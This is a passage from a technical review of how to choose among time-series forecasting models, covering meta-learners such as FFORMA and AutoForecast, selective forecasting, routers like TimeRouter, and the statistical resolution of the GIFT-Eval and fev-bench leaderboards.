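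On the M4 holdout set, choosing between Chronos and TimesFM in this way lowered the MASE from 1.206 to 1.065. This false gain of 0.141 is five times the router's real gain. The earlier version of the paper seems to contain this mistake. It reported a MASE of 0.989 for using pretrained models on the whole portfolio, but using the better pretrained model on each dataset would have given about 1.11.

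The oracle benefits from luck in the same way, especially when each model has made only one forecast per series. In *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*, Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff (2018) advise against using one of their own benchmarks, partly because single runs of highly random programs make the oracle look better than it is. Some of the gap between the router and its oracle may therefore be impossible to close. Averaging each model's error over several origins before finding the oracle would reduce the problem.

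#### Splitting by time and by source

Splitting by series alone puts the same dates in the calibration and held-out sets. A public holiday in the test week would affect sensors in both sets, so a threshold that suits the holiday would look good on both.

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) describes how large this effect can be for forecasting models. In an experiment on Madrid's public transport, researchers held back the metro series and trained a model on bus, train and road traffic. The average error was 248 when the training data ran through the metro's test period and 439 when it stopped before that period. Meyer and colleagues found a smaller effect in their own experiment on the 2020 stock market crash, with errors of about 190 and 217 up to the start of May. They recommend splitting the data by both time and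 series. How much the effect changes routing thresholds is unknown, but using a later origin guards against it and also tests whether last month's thresholds still work.

Having related series in both training and test data can give misleading results, even when the dates differ. In *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection*, Petelin and Cenikj (2025) tested selectors for optimization algorithms on 24 classes of problem, with 15 variants of each. When variants of the same class appeared in both training and test data, a selector given only the class label put 95% of algorithm pairs in the right order. A selector using 85 established features ordered about 90% correctly, and one that always predicted the average ranking ordered about 70% correctly. When whole classes were held out for testing, all three did about equally well.

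In the portfolio of M4 and traffic data, both sources appear in the calibration and holdout sets, so the logistic regression could do well just by distinguishing traffic data from M4 data. This is fine for a company whose future series will come from the same two sources. To test whether the rule works for a new source, the company would have to leave one source out of the calibration set.

#### Retraining and replacing the models

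Random splits do not show how much the result depends on a particular training run. The earlier version of the paper reports a MASE of 1.211 for DLinear on M4 Daily, slightly better than Chronos at 1.212, but the revised version reports 1.247 for DLinear. That difference of 0.036 is larger than the router's gain, and it changes which single model is best. On a small set of exchange rates, four runs of PatchTST scored 2.46, 2.82, 3.76 and 4.65.

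A selector's good result can also be due to luck. Lindauer and colleagues reran the winner of the 2017 competition with 1,500 random seeds on one task where it had done particularly well. Fewer than one seed in 200 matched the winning entry's score on that task, and with the median score the winner would have finished third. They also tested a simple selector on another task. It closed about a third of the gap to the oracle on the competition's own holdout set, but did worse than the single best model on 18 of 100 random holdout sets.

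New models can make a rule outdated. On M4 Daily, TimesFM 2.0 had a MASE of 1.426 and its successor, TimesFM 2.5, had 1.234. Thresholds fitted with the older model would probably have sent too few series to the newer one.

Adding a strong specialist can have the opposite effect. The earlier version of the paper included XGBoost, a gradient boosting program that the revised version left out. XGBoost scored 0.514 on the traffic data, better than both pretrained models in the revised study. With XGBoost among the candidates, the router might not have needed a pretrained model for traffic.

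### Withholding a forecast

Sometimes none of the available models will forecast a series well, and it may be better to issue no forecast. This is called selective forecasting. A feature is useful for this if it tracks how hard the series is to forecast, even if it doesn't help identify the best model.

In *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) predict how difficult a forecast will be before the forecasting model runs. They make forecasts from many past origins and convert each error into a percentile within its own series. If a series has 19 origins and a forecast's error is larger than 15 of the others, its percentile is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. They train a gradient boosting model to predict this percentile from features of the latest 12 months or eight quarters. The system withholds a forecast when the predicted percentile is above a cutoff,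 which they set on calibration data to reject a chosen share of forecasts.

They trained the system on one collection of series, adapted it with some earlier data from a second collection, and tested it on that second collection. The table gives the symmetric percentage error of the forecasts that remained after filtering, all made by a neural network called KAN. Another network, NHITS, gave similar results.

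| Test data | None withheld | 10% withheld | 40% withheld | 40% withheld by oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourism, monthly | 0.288 | 0.267 | 0.215 | 0.172 |
| Tourism, quarterly | 0.272 | 0.229 | 0.180 | 0.144 |
| M1 competition, quarterly | 0.143 | 0.115 | 0.042 | 0.033 |

The width of a model's prediction interval was a poor substitute. On the monthly tourism data, withholding the 40% of forecasts with the widest intervals raised the error of the rest to 0.325. Using the variation in the model's recent errors instead worked better, giving an error of 0.228. This method needs no training, so it is a sensible baseline, but it requires recent forecasts with known outcomes. In one of the six comparisons, on M1 quarterly data with NHITS, the difference between this method and the trained system was not statistically significant.

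Because the percentiles are relative to each series, the system learns when a series is harder to forecast than usual, but not which series are always hard. A low error on the remaining forecasts can also be misleading if someone still has to plan for the withheld cases, such as a retailer deciding how much of a product to order without a forecast. The study doesn't test a fallback, so a forecaster should choose one, such as the seasonal naive forecast or a planner's judgment, and include its errors in the comparison.

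Other systems rely more on the forecasting model itself. *Structure-Aware Graph Abstention for Reliable Selective Forecasting* (2026) makes its decision after the model has produced a forecast, so it can use both the history and the forecast. This doesn't save the computation needed to run the model.

A system can also withhold only part of a forecast. Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time-series Forecasting*, train a network to predict the value at each future step and the expected squared error of that prediction. One version of their method gives every issued step a fixed reward and stops where total expected error minus total reward is lowest. If the expected squared errors are 1, 2, 4 and 9 and the reward is 5, the running totals are −4, −7, −8 and −4, so the system issues the first three steps. The researchers use calibration series to set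 the reward so that the system issues a chosen share of steps on average.

Another version can start its forecast later in the horizon. After a road accident, for example, it could skip the next hour, when delays are hard to predict, and forecast the period after traffic returns to normal. On 24 datasets, the methods significantly outperformed existing ways of withholding forecasts.

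## Learning the choice from past forecasting tasks

The data filter fitted to the M4 series used four measurements to choose between two models. A meta-learner can handle many models and hundreds of measurements, because an algorithm learns the rule for choosing a model from past results. Li and colleagues trace the use of the term "meta-learning" in forecasting to a 2004 paper by Ricardo Prudêncio and Teresa Ludermir.

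### Building and using a meta-learner

1. Collect reference series that resemble the ones to be forecast, and split each into an earlier and a later part.
2. Fit every candidate model to the earlier part, forecast the later part and record the errors. This produces a performance table with a row for each series and a column for each model.
3. Measure the features of each series, using only the earlier part.
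4. Train a model to predict the errors, or the best candidate, from the features.
5. For a new series, compute the same features on the whole history, apply the trained model, and run whichever candidate it recommends.

The first four steps happen once, before any new data arrive. The second usually takes the most computation, since applying nine methods to each of 10,000 reference series requires 90,000 fits.

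For yearly, quarterly and monthly forecasts, Talagala, Li and Kang (2019) built the reference collection for *FFORMPP* from the series in two older forecasting competitions, M1 and M3, and added simulated ones. Those competitions had no weekly, daily or hourly series, so the collections for these frequencies were entirely simulated. The simulator, GRATIS, mixes several autoregressive models, which predict each value from the ones before it, and draws their settings at random so that the series vary. Talagala, Li and Kang then tested the trained system on the M4 series.

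### One choice, predicted errors or weights

Suppose ETS has an error of 0.80 on one reference series, Theta 0.90 and the naive forecast 1.40. Three related systems use these errors differently.

| System | What it learns from the series | Output for a new series | Methods to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFORMS | ETS was best | One method | One |
| FFORMPP | Errors of 0.80, 0.90 and 1.40 | A predicted error for each method | One or a few |
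| FFORMA | Errors of 0.80, 0.90 and 1.40 | A weight for each method | All |

FFORMS (feature-based forecast model selection, 2018) trains a random forest to predict which method will be best. Oracle describes a similar design for the model selector in its data science library, ADS. The design is simple but ignores the size of the errors, so the forest learns the same label whether ETS beat Theta by 0.10 or by 0.001.

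FFORMPP (feature-based forecast model performance prediction) predicts the MASE of every method with a single regression model that accounts for correlations between the methods' errors. The forecaster can then rank the methods and run only the top few. If two methods have almost the same predicted error, the forecaster can average them or use the one that needs less computation. According to Talagala and colleagues, the system is about as accurate as other ways of selecting or combining methods and takes less computation.

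FFORMA (feature-based forecast model averaging) uses a meta-learner to weight and combine the forecasts of nine methods. A forecaster has to run all nine on every new series, so the meta-learner improves the forecast but doesn't save computing time. Dropping the methods with the smallest weights and rescaling the remaining weights would save some of that time.

### How FFORMA sets its weights

Pablo Montero-Manso and colleagues, who published FFORMA in 2020, used gradient boosting to turn a series' features f into a score pₘ for each method m. The scores become positive weights that add up to 1:

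wₘ(f) = exp(pₘ) ÷ Σₖ exp(pₖ)

Training looks for the scores that minimize

loss = Σₙ Σₘ wₘ(fₙ) × Lₙₘ

where Lₙₘ is the error of method m on reference series n. This is the average error a forecaster would get by picking one method at random for each series, with the weights as probabilities.

If the current scores for the series above are 1 for ETS, 0 for Theta and −1 for the naive forecast, their exponentials are 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37. These add up to 4.09, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss on this series is 0.67 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 1.40 = 0.88, compared with 1.03 for equal weights. If the three methods forecast sales of 100, 110 and 130, the combined forecast is about 105.

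The product wₘ × (Lₘ − 0.88) is −0.05 for ETS, +0.005 for Theta and +0.05 for the naive forecast. The next tree changes each score in proportion to this product but in the opposite direction, so the ETS score rises, the naive score falls and the Theta score hardly moves. If two methods have almost equal errors, training does little to favour either, so a near-tie does much less harm than in FFORMS.

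The loss does not account for errors that cancel out, which is odd for a system that combines forecasts. For a group of series with identical features, the loss is lowest when all the weight goes to the method with the lowest average error. The weights stay spread out only because the number and size of the trees are limited.

Li and colleagues give the formula for what the loss leaves out. When the weights sum to 1, the squared error of a combined forecast equals the weighted average of the individual squared errors minus the spread of the forecasts, which is the weighted average of their squared distances from the combined forecast. If two equally weighted methods forecast 90 and 114 and the actual value is 100, their squared errors are 100 and 196, which average 148. Each forecast is 12 away from the combined forecast of 102, so the spread is 12² = 144. The combined forecast therefore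 has a squared error of 148 − 144 = 4.

FFORMA came second in the 2018 M4 competition, which covered 100,000 series. The competition scored each entry by averaging its symmetric percentage error and its MASE, after dividing each by the corresponding error of a seasonally adjusted naive forecast. The winner scored 0.821. FFORMA scored 0.838, about 7% lower than the 0.898 scored by a simple average of three exponential smoothing methods. Not all of this improvement came from the learned weights, because FFORMA also combined a larger and more varied set of methods.

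The M4 competition also suited FFORMA well because the method did not have to forecast unfamiliar series. Montero-Manso and colleagues trained it on the same series it had to forecast, holding back the end of each history to measure the errors.

### AutoForecast and its table of 322 models

*AutoForecast* (Abdallah, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) applied meta-learning to a much larger set of candidates. Its 322 models are versions of seven algorithms with different settings and either raw or smoothed data, including 50 versions of the forecasting program Prophet and 72 random forests. The performance table covers 348 datasets with 625 series in total, so filling it takes about 201,000 model runs if each series has one time window.

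AutoForecast computes more than 800 features and compresses them into a smaller set. Some of the original features, called landmarkers, are the settings and errors of a few simple models that it fits quickly. One part of the system predicts every model's error from the features of the current window. Another, a recurrent neural network, also uses the features and errors from earlier windows of the same dataset. Each part proposes a model, and AutoForecast picks the one with the lower predicted error.

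The longer journal version, *Evaluation-Free Time-Series Forecasting Model Selection via Meta-Learning*, compares AutoForecast with several alternatives. These are the results for the 308 datasets that contain a single series.

| Selector | Picked the best model | Picked one of the top 10 | Mean squared error | Seconds to select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best model | 2.5% | 12.0% | 0.0065 | 0.6 |
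| Best model on the most similar dataset | 2.2% | 7.9% | 0.0158 | 0.9 |
| Best model in the closest cluster (ISAC) | 0.8% | 4.1% | 0.0071 | 10.2 |
| Neural network (MLP) | 0.6% | 4.5% | 0.0351 | 1.3 |
| FFORMA | Not given | Not given | 0.0030 | 16.9 |
| AutoForecast | 4.0% | 21.5% | 0.0026 | 1.7 |

Picking at random would find the best model 0.3% of the time and one of the top ten 3.1% of the time. AutoForecast does much better than random selection, and its error is 60% below that of the single best model. But a record of past results doesn't guarantee a better choice. The three simpler meta-learners used the same performance table, and all had higher errors than the single best model.

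The difference between AutoForecast and FFORMA was not statistically significant (p = 0.99). AutoForecast's advantage over the single best model was significant on these datasets (p = 0.00009), but not on the 40 datasets that contain several series (p = 1.0). Its average error on those 40 was still 74% lower (0.0012 against 0.0046). The test gives little weight to the size of the largest differences, so the lower average probably reflects large gains on a few datasets and no consistent gain on the rest.

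The second set of results should also have been easier to achieve, because Abdallah and colleagues trained on some series from each of the 40 datasets and tested on others from the same datasets. Petelin and Cenikj showed that this can make a selector look better than it is. Even so, the single best model found the best candidate slightly more often than AutoForecast did (6.8% against 5.9%). These tables don't support the paper's main claim that AutoForecast is at least twice as good as its closest rival at selecting the best model.

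The tests are also narrower than most forecasting problems. Each window has only 16 observations, and the models forecast one step ahead. Many of the 800 features can't be calculated reliably from so few values, and a model that forecasts the next step well may forecast poorly 12 steps ahead.

Running all 322 models on a new dataset took 71 seconds, about 43 times as long as using AutoForecast. Training AutoForecast took 11 minutes, which doesn't appear to include filling the table. At 71 seconds per dataset, filling it would take about six hours for one window from each of the 308 datasets. Each later selection saves about 69 seconds, so it would take roughly 325 new datasets to recover the setup time. For other meta-learners that replace an exhaustive comparison, building the table also takes about as long as comparing every model on each reference series, so they save time overall only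 if they handle at least as many new series. Abdallah and colleagues have published their table, so a forecaster who is content with the same models doesn't need to build one.

### Synthetic reference series

Real reference collections may contain few series with a particular combination of properties. *ARIES* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore generated 1,500 synthetic series of 8,192 steps each and tested more than 50 models, mostly neural networks, on them. It describes each stretch of 336 steps with an eight-digit code that records properties such as trend strength, the number of seasonal cycles and the share of outliers.

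To recommend a model for a real dataset, ARIES computes codes for the dataset's history, finds the synthetic stretches with the most similar codes, and ranks the models by their average error on those stretches. This stage requires no training, and the search takes a few seconds to about a minute on an ordinary processor.

The synthetic results show large differences between models that a selector could use. On stretches with almost no trend, the neural network N-BEATS had the lowest mean absolute error, 0.119, compared with 0.143 for SOFTS, another neural network. On stretches with the strongest trends, SOFTS had an error of 0.056, compared with 0.323 for N-BEATS.

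Wang, Li and colleagues tested ARIES's recommendations on three real datasets. The ten models it recommended for each dataset included seven of the actual top ten on electricity demand, six on road traffic and four on transformer readings. However, some models do well on almost any data. In the paper's results, the ten models with the lowest average error over all the synthetic series include seven, six and three of the actual top ten. Matching models to the properties of the data therefore added one correct model out of 30.

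ARIES also ranked N-BEATS first on all three datasets, but N-BEATS came seventh on two of them and outside the top ten on the third. The paper reports hit ratios close to 1, but a shortlist seems to count as a hit if it contains just one of the top models. The paper doesn't report how much higher the recommended model's error was than the best model's.

### Asking a language model

Language models are trained on a lot of text about forecasting methods, so one might be able to choose a method without a performance table. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Efficient Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting via LLMs*, using AutoForecast's single-series data. They gave a language model the 16 observed values and the list of candidates, and asked it to pick an algorithm, its settings, and whether to use raw or smoothed data. In some prompts, they also included AutoForecast's features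 or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

The best results came from Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, when the prompt included the features. It picked one of the top ten models in 7.3% of cases, compared with 4.9% for GPT-4o, 3.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.6% for random choice. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference or lowered accuracy.

Wei and colleagues conclude that their approach outperforms traditional meta-learning, but the only meta-learners they compare it with are ISAC and the neural network, the two with the lowest top-ten rates in the table above. They leave out the single best model, which has a top-ten rate of 12.0%, and AutoForecast, which has 21.5%. Always choosing smoothed data raised Llama's rate only to 8.4%. Llama's mean squared error was also higher than the single best model's (0.0081 compared with 0.0065).

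Llama was also slower than AutoForecast. With the features included, its prompt was more than 20,000 tokens long and each selection took 6.7 seconds. It also gave incomplete or irregular answers more often than the other two language models. Gemini took only about a second, but it picked a top-ten model no more often than random choice would. The main advantage of using a language model is that nobody has to build a performance table. All three language models are now old, so the study can't show how well current ones would choose.

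Like a pretrained forecasting model, a language model may have seen public test series during training, and it may also have read which methods worked on them. This problem is more serious with newer models. Many of the series in AutoForecast's data come from Kaggle and other public sources, and Wei and colleagues didn't test whether the language model's choices came from memory. The low hit rates suggest that memory didn't help much, but a future study with better results would need to rule it out. It could use series recorded after the model's training ended, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi did, or check whether rescaling the values and removing any names makes the choices worse.

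Asking a language model for a shortlist is safer than asking it for one answer. *TimeSeriesScientist* (2025) describes a system that gives a language model a summary of the data and asks for the three most suitable forecasting models, with a range of settings to try for each. Backtesting can then reveal a poor suggestion, but it requires fitting three models.

### Where meta-learners fail and what the remedies cost

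#### Unfamiliar series

A meta-learner can only generalize to series like those in its table. When Wang, Li and colleagues replaced their synthetic reference series with the road traffic data, the number of correct models on the electricity shortlist fell from seven to four.

The most direct remedy is to add some of the forecaster's own series to the table, which means running every candidate model on each of them. At AutoForecast's 71 seconds per dataset, 1,000 new series would take about 20 hours.

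Simulated series help when real ones are scarce, but the forecaster still has to run every candidate model on them, and they may not reflect things that affect real data, such as promotions and stock shortages. They can differ from real series even in length. Talagala and colleagues used length as a feature, so they matched the lengths of their simulated series to those in M4, the collection they were about to forecast. They acknowledge that a forecaster may not know these lengths in advance.

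Another precaution, which takes almost no computation, is to check whether the new series' features fall within the range of the reference collection. If they don't, the forecaster can use the single best model. However, this check can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values.

#### New models

A meta-learner can recommend only the models in its table. Abdallah and colleagues note that FFORMA's methods now look dated, because they all fit one series at a time and most can't handle multiple seasonal cycles. AutoForecast's own table has no pretrained models.

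Adding a model to AutoForecast means running it on all 625 series and then retraining the meta-learner. ARIES needs only a new column in its table, filled by training the new model on the synthetic data and recording its errors. A language model needs no table, but the prompt may have to describe any forecasting model released after the language model was trained.

#### Near-ties

In AutoForecast's data, no model was the best on more than 0.7% of the datasets, and the best model usually changed from one time window to the next. One would expect this when many candidates are slightly different versions of the same algorithm. Which version ranks first is largely luck, so a selector trained only to predict the best model learns mostly noise.

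FFORMPP and FFORMA train on the errors, which requires no extra model runs because the table already contains them. Averaging the errors over several forecast origins reduces the noise, but using five origins requires five times as many model runs.

Another remedy is to merge models that perform alike. SimpleTS, a 2023 system developed for database monitoring at Alibaba Cloud, groups similar models before it trains its classifier. It also uses soft labels, which divide the weight of each label among several groups. After merging, the classifier can't pick the best model within a group, but this matters little when the differences between those models are mostly due to chance.

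Barak, Nasiri and Rostamzadeh (2019) point out in *Time series model selection with a meta-learning approach* that adding inconsistent candidate methods can make the training data worse, and that each error measure produces its own ranking. A company that measures its losses in money may therefore need to recalculate the table with its own measure. This takes little computation if it kept the forecasts, but if it kept only the errors, it has to run every model again.

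#### Features that miss what matters

Meta-learners can work better with fewer features. Barak and colleagues found that their meta-learners generally beat every individual method on data from the NN5 forecasting competition, and did even better after the researchers removed some features.

A feature can also be computed on the wrong stretch of data. *Exploring Accuracy Law for Deep Time Series Forecasters* (2025) found no obvious relation between a standard test of stationarity, applied to whole series, and the accuracy of neural networks. A measure of complexity based on the shorter windows that the networks process correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with the error of each of five models. Because the correlations were about the same for all five, the measure probably doesn't help much in choosing between them.

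Landmarkers can pick up patterns that ordinary features miss because they record how simple models perform on the new series, but fitting those models takes extra time. Li and colleagues describe a method from 2022 that needs more computation and uses the differences between the candidates' forecasts as features. It works even when the history is too short to measure reliably, but every candidate has to run on the new series before the meta-learner can set the weights.

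## Choosing among pretrained forecasting models

The router fitted to the M4 series chose between one pretrained model and one specialist. When all the candidates are pretrained, a forecaster can run several on recent data without training any of them and see which does best. But the newest pretrained models are accurate on so many kinds of data that using one everywhere may leave little for a selector to improve.

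Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, argues that pretrained models have really changed how organizations produce forecasts, since they can apply one model to a new dataset without training or selecting anything. But Hyndman does not think these models have yet been shown to be more accurate in general, and advises organizations to run rolling-origin backtests on their own data instead of relying on leaderboards. The backtests should include well-tuned statistical models, such as ETS, ARIMA, Theta and simple combinations of them. One reason to distrust leaderboards is that, of 401 datasets used with 22 pretrained models, Meyer and colleagues found that only 6% had never appeared in any model's training data.

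### Picking the winner of a backtest

Backtesting pretrained models takes little compute, but the results are noisy. Suppose one model's error is 3% lower than another's on average, but the difference on any one past window has a standard deviation of 20%. If the windows are independent, the better model has the lower average error in 56% of backtests with one window, 77% with 25 windows and 93% with 100. A single series rarely has that many recent windows, so forecasters have to pool windows from similar series.

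In *TW3Cast*, Thierry and Rochet (2026) tested this approach on GIFT-Eval, which divides its datasets into 97 tasks by frequency and horizon. For each task, they ran six pretrained models, two of them already fine-tuned, on roughly 100 to 600 windows from the end of the training data. They usually kept the best model, but when the result was close, they averaged models from different families. They then ranked this "tournament" among the 129 public entries on each task and averaged the ranks (lower is better).

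| Method | Mean rank |
|---|---|
| TiRex | 58.4 |
| Chronos-2 | 47.2 |
| TiRex-2 | 44.2 |
| Tournament on every task | 38.0 |
| Toto 2.0 2.5B, fine-tuned | 33.8 |
| Full TW3Cast system | 19.4 |

The tournament beat five of its six candidates but lost to the strongest, a version of Toto that its developer, Datadog, had fine-tuned partly on GIFT-Eval's training data. The tournament was therefore a good choice for a forecaster who didn't know which model was strongest, but anyone who already knew would have done better to use that model everywhere.

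The full system does much better because it also uses models that Thierry and Rochet fine-tuned and fixed averages of several models. It keeps the tournament for only 27 tasks. On the other 70, its mean rank works out to about 19, compared with 45 for the tournament, but the median reduction in MASE is only 2.0%. Many entries have nearly the same error, so a small improvement can move a system up many places.

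*Beyond Static Leaderboards* also provides evidence for a strong default. TimesFM 3.0 had the lowest error on at least five of the eight structural features in every group of tasks. On short-horizon GIFT-Eval tasks, it led on six, and Toto 2.0 led on the other two by less than 1%. Choosing the best model for each feature on those tasks would lower the average error by only about 0.2%. But these are averages over many series, so a selector that chooses a model for each series could gain more.

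Model rankings change from one kind of task to another. *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026) cites an evaluation of seven pretrained models on 72 datasets, in which the rankings differed between application areas and between datasets. Rankings can also change with the forecast horizon. In *t0* (2026), t0-alpha ranks 12th of 17 on GIFT-Eval's short-horizon tasks and sixth on its long-horizon ones.

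TW3Cast's error was more than 10% above that of its best candidate on 30 of the 97 tasks. As with the oracle on the M4 series, part of this gap may be luck that no selector could predict. When nothing indicates which model will be right, averaging the forecasts is better than choosing one. In an extreme example from *Think Before You Forecast* (2026), the actual value is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and one model always forecasts 1 while the other always forecasts −1. A selector can only guess, so its mean squared error is 2. Averaging the two forecasts gives 0, with a squared error of 1.

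### TimeRouter

*TimeRouter* (Ning, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a selector that, for each new series, picks one model when the evidence is good and otherwise averages the models. Its pool contains Chronos-2, FlowState, PatchTST-FM and Sundial.

1. Hide the last part of the history, run all four models on the rest and measure their errors on the hidden part.
2. Run all four models on the full history to get their forecasts.
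3. Assemble 305 numbers. These are 31 measurements of the series and the task, the history compressed to 128 points, 18 numbers about the backtest errors, and each model's forecast compressed to 32 points.
4. Give these numbers to four classifiers, one per model. Each estimates how likely its model is to be the best of the four. Rescale the four scores so that they add up to 1.
5. Use the top model if its score is at least 0.12 above the second and the four forecasts differ enough from each other. Otherwise, use a weighted average of the forecasts.

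The last step is a gate that measures how much the four forecasts disagree. It takes their standard deviation at each future step, divides it by the scale of the series, and averages the result over the horizon. This disagreement must be at least 0.02 for the gate to allow choosing a single model, because choosing one has little advantage over the average when the models nearly agree.

If the four models score 0.41, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.15, and the disagreement is 0.05, the first model leads by 0.16, so TimeRouter uses it. If the top two scores were 0.33 and 0.27, a lead of 0.06, TimeRouter would instead average the four models' forecasts, with weights inversely proportional to their backtest errors. Errors of 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.2 give weights of 0.36, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.18.

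To train the classifiers, Ning and colleagues took about 155,000 examples from GIFT-Eval's training data and labeled each with the model that had the lowest MASE. As in FFORMS, these labels ignore the size of the errors. The researchers also dropped the hardest examples, those on which even the best model had a MASE above 1.

TimeRouter has to run every candidate model twice on each new series, once for the backtest and once for the forecast, so it is not a data filter. Four models require eight runs per series. The published routing time of 9.9 milliseconds per series covers only the features and classifiers, not the forecasts. Training the classifiers takes about 110 seconds for a pool of 20 models, also excluding the forecasts needed to create the training examples.

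### How much TimeRouter gains

GIFT-Eval computes a model's overall error by dividing its MASE on each of 97 tasks by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE, then taking the geometric mean of the ratios. TimeRouter's error was 0.6765, about 3% lower than the 0.6978 of Chronos-2, the best single model in TimeRouter's pool.

Most of this gain came from the classifiers. Without the gate, always using the top-scoring model gave an error of 0.6778. The gate lowered the error by 0.0090 on long-horizon tasks and 0.0014 on medium ones, but raised it by 0.0014 on short ones. Models' forecasts tend to differ more at long horizons, so averaging helps more there. The type of classifier mattered little as long as it could combine features nonlinearly. Four such types gave errors between 0.6762 and 0.6787, compared with 0.6836 for logistic regression.

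Ning and colleagues also removed each model from the pool in turn.

| Model | Error when used alone | TimeRouter's error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.6978 | 0.6876 |
| PatchTST-FM | 0.7069 | 0.6814 |
| FlowState | 0.7262 | 0.6807 |
| Sundial | 0.7502 | 0.6834 |

Removing Chronos-2 from the pool does the most harm. Removing Sundial does the second most, even though it is the weakest model on its own, and Sundial is also the best partner for Chronos-2 in a pool of two (0.6847). A model that is worse on average can be useful if it does well where the others fail, so ranking candidates by average error is not the best way to fill a pool.

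Three things make the 3% gain less certain. The researchers trained the classifiers on earlier data from the same collections that supply the test tasks, so the result doesn't show how TimeRouter would do on an unfamiliar dataset. They also chose the four models partly for their leaderboard scores, which come from the test data. Finally, they didn't report the error of always using the weighted average, so it is unclear how much better choosing is than combining the four forecasts.

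### Other ways to route and combine

Ning and colleagues compare TimeRouter with several other systems that coordinate pretrained models. ZooCast represents series and models as vectors in a shared space and selects the models that best match the series, so it could avoid running the whole pool. Synapse runs the whole pool and changes how much weight each model gets from one time step to the next, without any training of its own. TSOrchestra uses a fine-tuned language model to decide how to combine forecasts. TimeCopilot uses a general-purpose language model to analyze the series and select models.

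| System | GIFT-Eval error |
|---|---|
| TimeRouter | 0.6765 |
| TSOrchestra | 0.6768 |
| ZooCast | 0.6920 |
| Chronos-2 alone | 0.6978 |
| Synapse | 0.6986 |
| TimeCopilot | 0.7051 |

The systems use different pools of models, so the table does not isolate the effect of the selection method. Synapse and TimeCopilot did slightly worse than Chronos-2 alone, perhaps only because they combined weaker models. The difference between TimeRouter and TSOrchestra is negligible.

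The table is also weak evidence of whether a language model is good at choosing. According to TimeCopilot's *First-Place Results on the GIFT-Eval Benchmark*, the system's entry cost less than $30 to compute and took the median of three pretrained models' forecasts. Taking a median doesn't require a language model. Language models also add delay. Ning and colleagues measured 473 milliseconds per series for MoiraiAgent, a similar system with a 3-billion-parameter language model, and estimated that TSOrchestra takes at least as long.

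FFORMA's method of learning weights also works with pretrained models. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) used it to combine ten of them, with a separate meta-learner for each combination of data frequency and horizon length. The ensemble, Toto 2.0 FnF, ranked first on GIFT-Eval at the time. On average, the five Toto models together received 39% of the weight, Chronos-2 received 32%, and the other four models shared the rest.

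Toto models received 39% of the weight, but they made up half of the pool, so equal weights would have given them 50%. Chronos-2 received more than three times its equal share of 10%. These figures don't support Khwaja and colleagues' conclusion that the 39% confirms Toto's strength. They don't show that Toto is weak either, because similar models may have split the weight between them.

Some leading entries involve almost no model selection. *RacineCast-1* (Racine.ai, 2026) combines four forecasts with the same weights for every series: 55% Toto 2.0 FnF, 20% Toto 2.0 2.5B, 20% TiRex-2 and 5% Chronos-2. Only the weights inside Toto 2.0 FnF adapt to the series. Racine.ai reported that RacineCast-1 would have ranked first on the leaderboard of July 7, 2026. The company fixed the weights before testing but selected this blend from 28 candidates, so some of its lead may be luck.

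### Current standings

GIFT-Eval's leaders change within months. By September 7, a version of RacineCast that its maker calls stronger was in tenth place. A week later, STRIDE with Synapse had the best mean rank, though at 14.9 it averaged only about 15th place per task. EXAONE-Forecast-Agent was second at 19.2.

In *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, Sikder and Pillutla (2026) examined the resolution of the GIFT-Eval leaderboard, which they define as the smallest true difference that a test at the 5% significance level would detect 80% of the time. In the top ten of September 7, the resolution was 6.8 places of mean rank, but the median gap between neighboring entries was 0.91. Detecting a gap that small would take about 48 times as many datasets. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no significant difference between any two neighboring entries in the top ten.

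The smallest difference in overall error that the benchmark could distinguish between neighboring entries in the top ten was about 5%, which is larger than TimeRouter's 3% gain over Chronos-2. The gain could still be real, because a router may be easier to compare with a model from its own pool, as their errors tend to rise and fall together.

A new entry can also reverse the order of two older ones when models are sorted by mean rank. If the new entry beats model B but not model A on a task, only B's rank gets worse. When three new entries arrived on September 7, the order of three older ones (Falcon-Agent, CastStar and limix_moe) was completely reversed, although nobody had rerun them. Rankings by overall error don't have this problem.

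All of the top ten entries select or combine several forecasting models, and nine came without code to reproduce them. Most people will therefore choose among released models, and TimesFM-3 is the strongest candidate for a default. It was among the 16 entries that Sikder and Pillutla could not distinguish from the leader on overall error, using their most reliable test for that measure.

*Timestral* (2026) gives TimesFM-3 an overall error of 0.6668 on GIFT-Eval, compared with 0.7050 for TimesFM 2.5. Within months of TimeRouter's publication, this one model, used for every forecast, had an error 1.4% below the 0.6765 of TimeRouter, which chooses among four older models. The router's users could add TimesFM-3 to the pool, but they would have to run it on the training examples and retrain the classifiers. How much a router would still gain over TimesFM-3 is unknown.

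The results on fev-bench are similar. TimesFM-3's MASE there was 37.8% below that of the seasonal naive forecast, compared with 33.7% for TiRex-2 and 30.2% for TimesFM 2.5. In mid-October, TimesFM-3 moved from third to second place when an unrelated entry joined the leaderboard. In November the newly released Timestral was fourth, but Sikder and Pillutla could not distinguish between any two adjacent models in the top ten on this leaderboard either.

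How a forecaster runs a model can matter more than which leading model they choose. Sikder and Pillutla cut the input to 512 steps on the 70 GIFT-Eval tasks with long enough histories. Error rose by 15.3% for both TimesFM 2.5 and the first version of Toto, and by 6.2% for Moirai 2.0. The best and worst of the leaderboard's top ten differed by 11.8% on the same tasks. On a subset of 12 tasks, TimesFM-3's error rose by 31.8%. The sizes of these increases are uncertain (the 95% interval for TimesFM 2.5 is 4% to 33%), but supplying more history is an easy improvement to try before building a router.

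### Choosing which model to fine-tune

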